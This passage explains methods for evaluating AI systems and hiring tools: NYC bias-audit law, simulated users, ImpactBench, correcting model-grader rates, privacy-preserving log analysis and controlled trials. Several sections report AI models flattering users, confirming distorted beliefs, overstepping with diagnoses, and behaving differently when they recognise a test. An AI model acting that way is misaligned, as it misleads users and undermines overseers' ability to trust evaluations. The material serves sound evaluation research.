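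A small group can also distort every other group's ratio. If the tool had selected four of the ten, their 40% selection rate would have been the highest. The Hispanic applicants' ratio would have dropped from 0.81 to 0.65, even though the tool had treated them the same way.

### New York City's Local Law 144

Since July 2023, New York City's Local Law 144 has required audits of this kind. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls it the world's first law to mandate published bias audits of commercial algorithms. An employer that uses an automated tool to screen applicants or candidates for promotion must have an independent auditor test it every year, publish a summary of the results, and notify the candidates. Fines can reach $1,500 per violation per day, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

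The law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human judgment. In practice, employers decide for themselves whether their tools qualify. The law also sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a very poor result and still comply.

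For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues spent hundreds of hours looking for the published audits. By early November 2024 they had found 116, in 44 reports from 31 organisations. They found audits for only about 2% of Fortune 500 companies, though almost all of these companies use applicant-tracking software, which often includes some automation. Outsiders can't tell whether a company without a published audit is ignoring the law or has decided that its tool doesn't qualify, the problem that gives *Null Compliance* its title.

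About half of the audits (53%) included at least one impact ratio below 0.8. But Gerchick and colleagues found so many problems with the data that neither the good nor the bad results mean much:

- 83% of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants, and in several the applicants with missing data far outnumbered the rest.
- 16% of the reports used test data, which the law allows when there is too little real data. One auditor generated applicants' scores with a random-number function.
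- Auditors may pool data from several employers that use the same tool, so an employer can publish an audit that contains none of its own applicants.
- 54% of the audits had an impact ratio above 1, which is impossible if the auditor divides by the highest rate. Auditors disagreed about which groups could serve as the comparison.

Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much the missing data could change the impact ratios. Suppose a group has *A* known applicants, the tool selected *S* of them, and another *x* applicants did not state their race. If all *x* belonged to this group, its selection rate would lie between *S*/(*A* + *x*) and (*S* + *x*)/(*A* + *x*). With 100 missing applicants, the Hispanic group in the table above would have a rate between 117/550 and 217/550, and an impact ratio between 0.66 and 1.23. By this method, 70% of the ratios in the real audits that disclosed how much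 data was missing have a lower bound below 0.8. The researchers acknowledge that assuming all the missing applicants belong to one group is extreme. The figure falls to 28% if the missing applicants have the same mix of races and sexes as the others.

The city has done little to check the audits. New York's State Comptroller reviewed enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it ineffective. The responsible city department relied mostly on complaints, but when the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's hotline with test complaints, 75% of the calls never reached the department. The department had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

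The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance, according to Timko and Schmidt's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*. Timko and Schmidt write for DCI Consulting, which sells these audits and so gains from stricter enforcement. The department accepted ten of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part, but declined to investigate why it gets so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody has complained about. It has since gained a new commissioner, more money and more staff. In *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), an alert to clients, the law firm WilmerHale expects tougher enforcement in general and advises companies to list their automated hiring tools.

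Even full compliance with the law would leave much untested. For tools that score applicants, the law bases the impact ratio on the share of each group scoring above the median. Suppose equal numbers of men and women apply, and 52% of the men and 48% of the women score above it. The impact ratio is 0.92, which is close to parity. But if the employer interviews only the top tenth, and that includes 13% of the men and 7% of the women, the ratio for interviews, which matters more to applicants, is 0.54.

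The required audits also cover only race and sex, leaving out age, disability and pregnancy. They don't test whether the tool picks people who can do the job, and a tool that chose at random would get a ratio close to 1 for every large group. They don't cover the final choice by a recruiter or another tool either.

### Simulated users

A **simulated user** is a language model instructed to play a person using the system under test. The team gives it a character, a goal and some facts, and it writes each message in response to the system's last answer.

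Simulated users cost little more than computing time, so a team can run thousands of conversations overnight. They can play a suicidal teenager or a parent with a feverish baby without putting anyone at risk. They can also be reset for every new version of the system, whereas human participants remember what worked last time. However, simulated users may not behave like people.

Two studies from 2026 tested this with τ-bench, a set of customer-service tasks. A customer, normally simulated, asks for something like a refund or a changed flight, and an AI agent has to carry out the request while following company policy. A program then marks the agent right or wrong, mainly by checking the final state of the company's database.

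Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, put people in the customer's place. They recruited 451 US residents in three separate groups, and each group worked through all 165 tasks with the same agent, GPT-5.2. The researchers then had 31 language models play the customer in the same tasks. To measure how closely each model resembled the people, they created the User-Sim Index (USI):

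USI = [D1 + D2 + D3 + D4 + (1 − ECE) × 100 + Eval] / 6

D1 to D4 compare how people and simulators write. Each averages the scores of several features, such as the share of messages that contain a polite word. If a feature has the value *M* for the simulator and *H* for people, its score is 2 × min(*M*, *H*) / (*M* + *H*) × 100. For example, 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, which gives a score of 2 × 1 / 30 × 100, or about 7.

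The expected calibration error (ECE) measures the gap between the agent's success rate with simulators and its success rate with people. It is the average gap across five bands of task difficulty, weighted by the number of tasks in each band. Eval is (1 − MAE) × 100, where MAE is the average gap between a model's ratings and people's ratings of the same conversations, on a scale from 0 to 1.

The best simulator, DeepSeek-V3.1, scored 76.0, and people scored 92.7. The human score comes from comparing the three groups with one another, so it is roughly the upper limit for a simulator.

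| Component | People | Best simulator |
|---|---|---|
| D1: communication style | 87.4 | 45.1 |
| D2: how much information they give, and when | 97.9 | 86.6 |
| D3: clarification and uncertainty | 88.0 | 74.5 |
| D4: reaction to errors | 93.5 | 87.6 |
| Agent's success, (1 − ECE) × 100 | 91.9 | 88.1 |
| Ratings (Eval) | 97.4 | 74.3 |
| **USI** | **92.7** | **76.0** |

Most of the difference comes from style and ratings. The index gives all six components equal weight, so whether that difference matters depends on the purpose of the test. GPT-4o scored only 71.2 overall, but its calibration error was 0.096, close to the 0.081 between groups of people. It may be a better choice for estimating success rates than some higher-ranked simulators.

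The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people, but most of the general-purpose simulators produced higher success rates, up to 77.8%. Zhou and colleagues attribute this to simulators giving their details early, staying polite and rarely objecting when the agent makes a mistake. In one task, returning an air purifier, the simulator finished in three turns, while the human customer took eight.

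Simulators also tended to give higher ratings than people did. GPT-5.1's ratings were higher by 55% of the scale for how human-like the agent seemed and by 18% for its overall performance, but slightly lower for whether it had completed the task.

The benchmark's automatic marking also often differed from the customers' judgments. Customers considered the task a success in 70.6% of the conversations that the program had marked as failures, and a failure or only a partial success in 33% of those it had passed. The customers' judgments can also be wrong, because customers can't see the database and may be satisfied with a refund that went to the wrong card.

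Simulators are hard to make more realistic. When the researchers told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually and show frustration, its index on 50 tasks fell from 70.9 to 64.6. Outside OpenAI's GPT series, stronger models weren't reliably better simulators, so we shouldn't assume that today's models simulate users well. The human data also has weaknesses, because the participants were playing a role and didn't need the refund. The researchers also used a model to screen out poor role-playing, which may have removed some of the messier conversations.

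Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) ran a similar comparison in *Lost in Simulation*, with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. GPT-4o was the agent throughout. They first ran each retail task five times with GPT-4o as the simulated customer. They then picked three tasks for each number of successful runs, from zero to five.

The agent's success rate on these 18 tasks was therefore 50% with simulated customers, compared with 45.2% with US participants. These averages are only about five points apart because larger errors in opposite directions partly cancel out. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the hardest tasks, where it had never succeeded with a simulator, but only 39.0% of the time on tasks with 60% simulated success. The average gap across the six levels was 15.1 points. Some of this is probably chance, because five runs per task give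 a noisy estimate and a simulated success rate of 0% can only be too low.

The gap also depended on who the customer was. For participants aged 18 to 34, the results were:

| Participants | Average gap from simulator, in points | Agent's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| US, Standard American English | 13.0 | 49.2% |
| Kenya | 15.6 | 43.5% |
| Nigeria | 17.6 | 43.7% |
| India | 18.9 | 46.2% |
| US, African American Vernacular English | 18.9 | 41.0% |

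Success rates did not differ significantly between countries. Across all ages, they did differ significantly between speakers of Standard American English and speakers of African American Vernacular English, a gap that a team testing only with simulators would miss. The gap grew with age. Among people over 55, the agent succeeded 52.1% of the time with Standard American English speakers and 33.4% of the time with African American Vernacular English speakers, though the latter group had only 22 people.

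The measured success rate also depends on which model simulates the user. On the full set of 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67.0% of the time when Claude Sonnet 3.7 played the customer and 75.9% when Sonnet 4.5 did. An operator who switched simulators between two tests could mistake the difference for an improvement in its product.

Simulators may also point developers to the wrong problem. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated customers and 45 with human ones. The agent alone was at fault in 48.9% of the simulated conversations but only 24.5% of the human ones, where the cause was more often something the customer did. The same seems to be true of health chatbots, since simulated patients did not predict the failures that Bean and colleagues saw with human participants.

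Simulators are still worth using. Zhou and colleagues suggest using them for broad comparisons, then having people complete a smaller set of easy and hard tasks to check whether the ranking and main conclusions hold. For the chest-pain test, the team could run every case with a simulator and recruit a few dozen people, including older people and speakers of different dialects, to act out some of the cases.

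### ImpactBench

*Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (Archiwaranguprok, Kirkland and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated users to test how models treat people. It turns 26 existing and newly submitted benchmarks into 809 yes-or-no criteria about a model's behaviour. Of these, 460 describe desirable behaviour, such as encouraging a user to think a problem through, and 349 describe harmful behaviour, such as flattering the user excessively. A model passes a criterion if it shows the desirable behaviour or avoids the harmful one.

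For each criterion, a language model wrote three scenarios, each in a teenage and an adult version. The two versions are not strictly matched pairs, because other details of the conversation change along with the age. Claude Sonnet 5 then played the user in conversations of up to six turns with each of ten models, 48,540 in total. One reason to test with conversations is that models can do worse in them. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues cite research in which 15 leading models performed about 39% worse, on average, when instructions arrived over several turns instead of all at once.

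The models showed the desirable behaviour in 68.7% of the relevant conversations (95% interval 66.2% to 71.0%) and avoided the harmful one in 53.1% (50.4% to 55.6%). The intervals come from a cluster bootstrap that keeps conversations about the same criterion together. For physical health, the figures were 72.9% and 34.9%. The models often gave useful information but also overstepped, for example by making diagnoses or recommending medicines without a clinician.

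The scenarios instruct the simulated user to provoke a failure and to change tactics if the model resists, so the result does not mean that two-thirds of ordinary health conversations go wrong. Reviewers on the project judged that the simulated user put significant or extreme pressure on the model in 71% of the conversations they rated. Despite its name, ImpactBench measures what models do, not what happens to people afterwards.

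A model grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, decided whether each behaviour had occurred. It saw the conversation and the criterion but wasn't told whether the behaviour counted as good or bad. Archiwaranguprok and colleagues checked it in three ways:

- They had it grade 240 conversations three times. It gave the same verdict every time for 82.5% of them.
- Ten experts from the project reviewed 87 verdicts. They agreed with 80.5%, disagreed with 6.9% and were unsure about the rest.
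- Outside experts also reviewed a sample. The majority view matched the grader's in 83.3% of cases, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.667. Kappa measures agreement beyond what chance would produce, from 0 for none to 1 for perfect.

The first check shows only that the grader is consistent, since it could make the same mistake three times. The outside review is the most informative, and it suggests that about one verdict in six is wrong or at least debatable. Errors at that rate can shift a pass rate by several points unless the evaluator corrects for them. The grader, GPT-5.6 Luna, may also be more accurate for some models than others, since it was one of the ten models tested and graded its own conversations. Claude Sonnet 5 also played the user in conversations with itself. A second grader from another company would be an easy check on the rankings.

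### What outside auditors can reach

Outside testers can usually test only what they can reach through a public interface. ImpactBench ran most of its scenarios without a system prompt, so its scores apply to the models themselves and may not hold for a health chatbot built on one of them. Some testers can't access the product at all, as happened to Fraile Navarro and colleagues with ChatGPT Health.

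Outside testers with access to the live chatbot still can't see which version answered or draw test cases from real conversations. Models can also sometimes recognise that they are being tested and behave differently.

New York's experience suggests that legal powers help only if someone uses them. The city could have asked employers for more than their published summaries but rarely did. Gerchick and colleagues had no such powers and depended on what companies chose to leave online. Some employers overwrote the previous year's audit by posting the new one at the same web address. The researchers recommend that future laws require employers to file every audit with the regulator, in a standard format that includes the tool's version number, and that the regulator publish them all in one place.

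Before starting, an auditor of the health chatbot should ask the operator for a version that won't change during the test, the chatbot's standing instructions, and a sample of real conversations. The auditor, not the operator, should draw the sample.

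## Estimating how often things go wrong from records of real use

Scripted tests show how the chatbot handles the cases a team thought to write, but not how often those cases come up. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, error rates on its deliberately difficult mental-health tests do not represent average traffic. To estimate how often the health chatbot misses an emergency in ordinary use, the team has to count missed emergencies in stored conversations. The team can't read them all, so a model grader reads most of them and people check a sample of its work.

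### From stored conversations to a rate

1. Choose the unit to count, such as conversations, and draw a random sample.
2. Define the label. Here, a missed emergency is a conversation in which the user describes symptoms that need emergency care and the chatbot recommends something less urgent.
3. Run the model grader on the whole sample, with one model version and one prompt throughout.
4. Have clinicians label a random subsample without seeing the grader's verdicts.
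5. Use their labels to correct the grader's rate.
6. Report the corrected rate by group and over time, with intervals.

The rate of a problem per user can differ from its rate per conversation. The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations* gives OpenAI's rough estimate that 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or about 560,000 people a week, show signs of psychosis or mania. The share of conversations with such signs is probably lower, since most of these users presumably also use ChatGPT for everyday tasks such as finding recipes and writing emails.

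The clinicians' labels are also imperfect. Experts who rated ChatGPT's answers in sensitive conversations agreed with one another only 71–77% of the time, according to The Star's *How OpenAI is making ChatGPT safer space for mental health conversations* (2025). A sensible approach is to have three clinicians label each difficult conversation and take the majority view.

### Correcting the grader's rate

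A grader's sensitivity is the share of true cases it flags, and its specificity is the share of non-cases it leaves unflagged. Suppose the team samples 100,000 conversations about chest pain, the true rate of missed emergencies is 0.5%, and the grader has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 99%:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Missed emergency** | 450 | 50 | 500 |
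| **Anything else** | 995 | 98,505 | 99,500 |
| **Total** | 1,445 | 98,555 | 100,000 |

The grader flags 1.445% of the conversations, nearly three times the true rate, and only 31% of its flags are real. If the team knows the grader's error rates, it can work backwards:

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The corrected rate here is (0.01445 + 0.99 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.99 − 1) = 0.00445 / 0.89, or 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for any rate that comes from a model grader.

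For rare harms, the estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity is 98.6% instead of 99%, the same 1,445 flags imply a true rate of 0.00045 / 0.886, or about 0.05%, which is a tenth of the estimate at 99%.

The team can't measure specificity that precisely with a modest number of human labels. Suppose clinicians have labelled 1,000 safe conversations and 100 missed emergencies. The 95% interval for the true rate, using Lee and colleagues' formula, runs from zero to a little over 1%. Almost all of this uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, so grading another million conversations would hardly narrow the interval.

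### Why rare harms need human checks

The clinicians can get a better estimate by reading a random sample of the flagged conversations. If they read 400 and confirm 31%, the confirmed cases alone put the rate at 0.45%, give or take 0.07 percentage points. They also need to read some unflagged conversations, because the grader overlooks some of the emergencies the chatbot missed. A random sample of 2,000 would contain about one such case, and finding one would mean that overlooked cases add between almost nothing and nearly 0.3 points to the rate. The upper limit is still uncertain, but the team now knows that the chatbot misses an emergency in at least about 0.4% of these conversations.

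Clinicians should receive the flagged and unflagged conversations shuffled together. People tend to overlook what they rarely see, a bias known as the prevalence effect. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (Epping and Caplin, 2026) describes a field experiment that reduced these misses by giving labellers feedback on an even mix of cases and non-cases, and by asking for probabilities instead of yes-or-no answers.

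*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how Pinterest estimates each day what share of views goes to posts that break its rules. The system samples risky-looking and widely seen posts more often, then weights the results to correct for this, so a post that was ten times as likely to enter the sample counts for a tenth as much. A language model labels the sample at less than a tenth of the cost of human review.

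Because violations are rare, Pinterest's team tunes the model's instructions mainly to avoid false positives. With a true rate of 0.1%, a false positive rate of 0.1% would make about half the flags wrong. When the measured rate jumps, the team reruns the labels on the same posts and has experts review the posts that most affect the result before accepting the change as real. The system has run daily for over a year, but Pinterest keeps the absolute rates confidential, so outsiders can't check them.

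Dobi and colleagues also found that the measured rate correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports, so a team that relied on the chatbot's report button could reach quite different conclusions.

Comparing groups requires human-labeled conversations from each one. Suppose the chatbot misses emergencies at the same 0.5% rate for everyone, but the grader's specificity is 99% for standard English and 98% for another dialect. The grader would flag 1.4% of conversations in standard English and 2.4% of those in the other dialect. Without separate human labels, the team would mistake the grader's errors for a difference in how often the chatbot misses emergencies.

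High agreement with human labels is also weak evidence that a grader can detect a rare harm. In a study of about 4.5 million Claude conversations, Anthropic revised its definitions and prompts until people and Claude agreed on more than 80% of labels. If 0.5% of cases were missed emergencies, a grader that never flagged anything would agree with a perfect clinician 99.5% of the time.

### Combining many machine labels with few human ones

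**Prediction-powered inference** uses the human labels to measure the average error in the machine labels, then subtracts it. *Prediction-Powered Inference* (2023) introduced the method. In its simplest form:

estimate = machine rate in the whole sample + (human rate − machine rate) in the human-labelled subsample

Suppose the grader flags a more common fault, such as failing to ask how long the pain has lasted, in 30% of 100,000 conversations. Clinicians label a random 1,000 of them and find the fault in 22%, while the grader flags it in 28% of the same 1,000. The corrected estimate is 30% + (22% − 28%) = 24%. If the grader's labels differ from the clinicians' on a tenth of the subsample, the margin of error is about 1.9 points, compared with 2.6 points for the clinicians' labels alone. Without the grader, clinicians would have to label nearly twice as many conversations to get the same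 precision.

A refinement called PPI++ gives the machine labels less weight when they are less informative, so a poor grader does little harm. *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) explains that bad predictions fail to narrow the interval but do not make it wrong. The free software that comes with *Power Analysis for Prediction-Powered Inference* (2026) calculates how many human labels a study needs.

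Researchers disagree about which correction is better. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) proves that prediction-powered inference gives less variable estimates than the Rogan–Gladen formula. Lee and colleagues reply that prediction-powered inference becomes biased if the true rate in the human-labelled set differs from the rate in the data being graded. The Rogan–Gladen formula still works in that case, provided the grader's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets.

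A grader's error rates often change from one model to another. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, tested graders on two models' answers to biology questions. For one grader, sensitivity plus specificity minus 1, which is 0 for a useless grader and 1 for a perfect one, was 0.18 on the first model's answers and 0.53 on the second's. Comparing the two models using the grader's error rates on only one of them could produce a confident result in favour of the wrong model.

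After every update to a live chatbot, the team should draw a fresh random subsample for clinicians to label, so that prediction-powered inference is safe to use. The Rogan–Gladen formula is mainly useful when the only human labels are old, and the team should then treat the result with suspicion.

If a team checks the rate daily, an ordinary 95% interval will eventually miss the true rate by chance and set off a false alarm. *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026) describes intervals that stay valid no matter how often the team checks, and a way to choose which items people should label next. In a test on misinformation in news headlines, the method needed 616 human labels for an interval ten points wide, compared with 742 for the best alternative.

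### Clio and privacy

Health conversations are private, and most users don't expect the operator's staff to read them. Anthropic's Clio is the origin of a widely used compromise. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it works:

1. A language model summarises each conversation, for example by topic, and leaves out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries into clusters and drops any cluster with too few conversations or accounts.
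3. A model writes a title and description for each cluster, again without private details.
4. Another model reads the descriptions and removes any that still contain private information.
5. Analysts browse the remaining clusters, arranged from broad themes to narrow ones.

When Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, it recovered the right categories 94% of the time. An audit of 5,000 real conversations found no clusters with private data. Processing 100,000 conversations cost about $49.

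These tests don't guarantee privacy, and Tamkin and colleagues say that Clio's free-text descriptions make a formal guarantee difficult. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) has since shown that private information can leak from such summaries.

The minimum cluster size can also cause Clio to miss rare harms. If the chatbot gives dangerous advice about a rare drug to 15 people, their conversations may form a cluster too small to appear. Clio is good for discovering problems nobody thought to look for, but a team should count a known rare harm with a classifier that labels every conversation.

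Privacy also conflicts with the human checks, because someone has to read the random subsample. The team could ask users for permission, although those who agree may differ from the rest. Or it could remove names from the conversations and let a few clinicians read them on a secure system.

### Two large log studies

*How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) sampled one message from each of about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to mid-2025. A tool removed identifying details, then language models labelled each message's topic, its purpose and whether it was for work, using up to ten earlier messages as context. No researcher read any of the messages. Messages unrelated to work rose from 53% of the total in June 2024 to 73% a year later.

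To validate the labels, the researchers compared them with human judgments on WildChat, a public collection of conversations that users of another chatbot had agreed to share. Using WildChat protects the privacy of ChatGPT's users, but the grader's error rates may be different on ChatGPT conversations. The check was also small. Thoughtful Technologist's *How People Use ChatGPT* reports that it covered 149 conversations, and that agreement between human labellers (kappa) was 0.46 for topic and only 0.13 for whether the user seemed satisfied. The study found that good interactions went from three times as common as bad ones to more than four times as common, but this is weak evidence that ChatGPT's answers improved, because the human labellers barely agreed on which interactions were good.

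Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for conversations that might weaken users' own judgment. They analysed 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. A cheap model screened out irrelevant ones, such as purely technical requests, and a stronger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on three risks:

- **distorted beliefs**, for example when Claude confirms that the government is following the user
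- **outsourced moral judgment**, when the user lets Claude decide who is right or wrong
- **outsourced action**, when the user sends messages or makes personal decisions as Claude dictates

Severe potential for distorted beliefs was the most common of the three severe types, appearing in 0.076% of conversations. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential for any of the three appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5% of those about health and wellness, and under 1% of those about software.

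The validation is too weak to establish 0.076% as an exact rate. More than 95% of the model's ratings were within one level of the human rating, but this measure counts "moderate" and "severe" as a match. If the model wrongly rated 0.04% of conversations as severe, about half the severe cases would be false. The screening step, on the other hand, missed about a tenth of the relevant conversations. The published intervals cover only sampling error. The gap between relationships and software is much larger and so more credible, unless the grader is especially prone to false alarms in emotional conversations.

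Sharma and colleagues also looked for users who treated Claude as an authority over them. The cluster summaries showed that many conversations had been flagged by mistake, because the users were claiming authority over Claude and telling it to call them "Master".

The researchers also found that these risks seemed to increase between late 2024 and late 2025. They measured this trend in conversations where users had left feedback, so it could reflect a change in who leaves feedback. Users gave risky conversations a thumbs-up more often than average, which is a good reason not to use such ratings as a measure of safety.

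### When the reviewers change

A rate can also change because different people, or a different model, are doing the labelling. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an AI agent that interviews job applicants by video for the recruitment firm micro1. From March to August 2026, reviewers scored 2,611 recorded interviews on nine aspects, such as delays and sound quality. The average score rose by only 0.002 standard deviations a month.

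A stricter reviewer, B, joined in May. Reviewer A scored part of every batch of interviews, and from May B scored about half of each. In the same batches, B's scores were 0.79 standard deviations lower than A's. Both were reviewing the same agent in the same two weeks, so this difference should come from the reviewers.

Zhang and Esposito fitted a regression with one term for each batch and one for each reviewer, then smoothed the batch results. After this adjustment, the score rose by 0.102 standard deviations a month and by 0.53 over the whole period. Between 9 May and 10 August, the adjusted score rose by 0.48, while the growing share of interviews scored by reviewer B lowered the average by 0.34.

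The adjustment assumes that B was equally strict throughout. This is only roughly true, as the gap between the reviewers ranged from 0.53 to 0.90. But A's scores alone, which need no adjustment, rose by 0.124 a month. The reviewers differed most on delays and hardly at all on whether the video froze, and B flagged fewer critical failures than A, so subtracting one number from all of B's scores would have distorted the results for particular faults.

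The researchers used support tickets as an outside check. From May to mid-September, tickets about interviews fell by about 10% a month relative to tickets about technical issues, which came from the same users through the same system. Most of this relative fall came from growth in technical tickets, since the number of interview tickets stayed roughly flat. But the number of interviews roughly doubled, and interview tickets per interview fell by 7% a month.

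Together, these checks make it likely that the agent improved. They can't rule out that the interviews became easier, because the mix of jobs and applicants changed. The study also had no comparison group without evaluation, so it doesn't show that the reviews caused the improvement.

The same problem arises when an operator upgrades its model grader. The team should have the old and new graders label the same conversations for a while, just as A and B overlapped. It should also keep an overall rating alongside the checklist. When a test version of the interviewing agent got worse in June, reviewers' overall ratings fell from 8.5 to 3.9 out of 10, while the checklist scores barely changed.

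Evaluations also go out of date. Much of the change in the agent happened between recorded software releases. Zhang and Esposito estimate that after about five weeks without new scores (the uncertainty range is one to 21 weeks), the firm could no longer have ruled out a change as large as the one around its biggest release.

### What the records leave out

Samples of usage records can leave some people out entirely. Chatterji and colleagues excluded users who had opted out of model training, users who gave their age as under 18, logged-out users, and deleted conversations. These exclusions are reasonable for privacy, but if the operator of a health chatbot made them, it would learn nothing about a 15-year-old with chest pain and little about people who delete embarrassing questions.

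Some people use several AI services and may move tasks from one to another. Technical help fell from 12% of ChatGPT messages to about 5% in a year, and Chatterji and colleagues suggest programmers had moved to coding tools outside ChatGPT. A drop in chest-pain questions could mean people are healthier or that they now ask another chatbot.

A system's measured rate of poor answers can fall because dissatisfied users leave. Suppose the chatbot gives a poor answer to 40% of the 1,000 users who write in a dialect and to 5% of the other 9,000, with one conversation each. The overall rate is 8.5%. If half the dialect users give up, the rate falls to 6.8% the next month, though the chatbot hasn't changed. *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026) makes a related criticism of large log studies, which describe the whole population of users but miss how each person's use develops. Following the same users over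 time, with their consent, would show who left but not why.

Most importantly for the chest-pain decision, the conversation usually ends before the user acts. In 0.018% of conversations, Sharma and colleagues found signs that users had acted on Claude's guidance against their own values, for example by sending a message it wrote and then regretting it. They consider this a lower bound, because people who regret something rarely come back to tell the chatbot. Someone who stops replying after being advised to go to hospital may have gone, felt better or decided to wait until morning.

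## Measuring effects with controlled trials and staged rollouts

The team can learn what people do after a conversation ends by following them, but measuring the chatbot's effect also requires a comparison with similar people who did not use it. Comparing people who chose to use a chatbot with people who didn't is rarely good enough, because the two groups may already differ. *Healthcare Utilization, Chronic Condition Management, and Workplace Functioning* (2026) compares active users of Ash, a mental-health chatbot, with people who had registered but were not active. The active users reported better mental and physical health. Ash may have helped them, but people who are coping well may also find it easier to keep up with an app. The researchers warn against treating the difference as an effect of Ash.

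Random assignment solves this problem. If something like a coin toss decides who gets the chatbot, the two groups will on average be alike in age, illness, caution and everything else, including traits nobody thought to measure. Any later difference too large to be chance must then come from the assignment.

A controlled trial of a chatbot measures the average effect on its participants of getting one version of the chatbot instead of whatever the control group had. The average can be zero even if some participants gained and others lost, and the trial alone doesn't show which feature of the chatbot caused the effect.

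### Being offered a chatbot and using it

Many people who get access to a system never use it. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a month-long experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a large public hospital in China. The researchers randomly offered some patients a chatbot before their appointment, and 17% of those offered it used it. Patients offered the chatbot were 4.6 percentage points less likely to get a prescription (the usual rate was 87%) and 2.7 points more likely to have a diagnostic test (usually 23%).

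These figures are **intention-to-treat** effects, which compare everyone who got the offer with everyone who didn't. If the offer changed nothing for the 83% who ignored it, the whole difference comes from the 17% who used the chatbot:

effect of use = 4.6 / 0.17 = 27 points

This estimate applies only to patients who would use a chatbot if a hospital offered one. It would also be too high if the invitation led some patients to prepare better without opening the chatbot. But it is much more reliable than comparing users with non-users, because the users were more often young, male, employed and new to the hospital.

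Prescriptions may have fallen because of the chatbot's advice. In the chat logs, it attached a caution to 90.8% of its mentions of traditional Chinese medicine and 87.6% of its mentions of antibiotics, but it recommended diagnostic tests without reservation 94.5% of the time. Doctors' decisions shifted in the same direction. It is unclear whether patients were better off, because Chen and colleagues can't tell how many of the missing prescriptions were necessary.

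### Choices in designing a trial

A team first chooses who takes part. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation*, Tan, Thompson and colleagues (2026) tested a Google chatbot that helps patients prepare for a doctor's appointment. They randomly assigned 5,960 English-speaking adults in the United States who used Android. Only 1,656 started, and the analysis covers 802. The researchers dropped conversations that were empty, unrelated to health or started from the wrong part of the app, and a few from ineligible people. They kept 46% of the conversations in the groups with the new chatbot but only 37% in the control group. A chatbot's replies can influence whether a conversation turns to health, so the remaining groups may no longer be fully comparable. A team can avoid this by basing exclusions only on information it had before the assignment.

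The team must also choose between real and staged tasks. With staged tasks, every participant can face an emergency, doctors can agree on the right answer beforehand, and nobody gets hurt. But participants read about symptoms that, in real life, they would have to notice and describe themselves. Real tasks show genuine behaviour, but serious cases are rare.

A controlled trial measures a system's effect relative to whatever the control group uses. In Tan and colleagues' trial, the control group used a chatbot built on the same model as the new one (Gemini 2.5 Flash) but with minimal instructions. Afterwards, 73.8% of people with the new chatbot felt prepared for their visit, compared with 57.0% of the control group. The difference estimates the value of the extra instructions, which is what a developer choosing between the two designs needs to know. It provides little evidence about whether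 having a chatbot is better than having none.

The team should also name one main outcome before the trial starts. If it tests 20 unrelated outcomes that the chatbot doesn't affect, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look statistically significant at the usual 5% threshold. The trial then has to last long enough to measure the main outcome. The team can measure whether users feel prepared within minutes, but it takes weeks to find out what happened at the appointment.

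### How many people a trial needs

The required sample depends mostly on how common the outcome is and how small a change the team wants to detect. To compare two rates, *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard formula gives the number of people per group:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the change if it is real.

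Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, used similar assumptions to plan a trial of an AI assistant for clinicians in Kenya. They wanted to detect a fall in treatment failures from 2% of patients to 1%:

1. The formula gives 7.84 × (0.0196 + 0.0099) / 0.0001, or about 2,310 patients per group.
2. The researchers assigned clinicians, not patients, to the groups. Patients of the same clinician tend to have similar results, so each extra patient adds less information. They allowed for this with a design effect of 1.5, which raises the number to about 3,470.
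3. They expected to lose 10% of patients before the end, so they needed 3,470 / 0.9, or about 3,860 per group.
4. Two groups make about 7,700 patients. The actual target was 9,000, which left a margin.

Halving treatment failures would be a large effect for any tool. Detecting a smaller fall, from 2% to 1.5%, would take about 36,000 patients by the same calculation.

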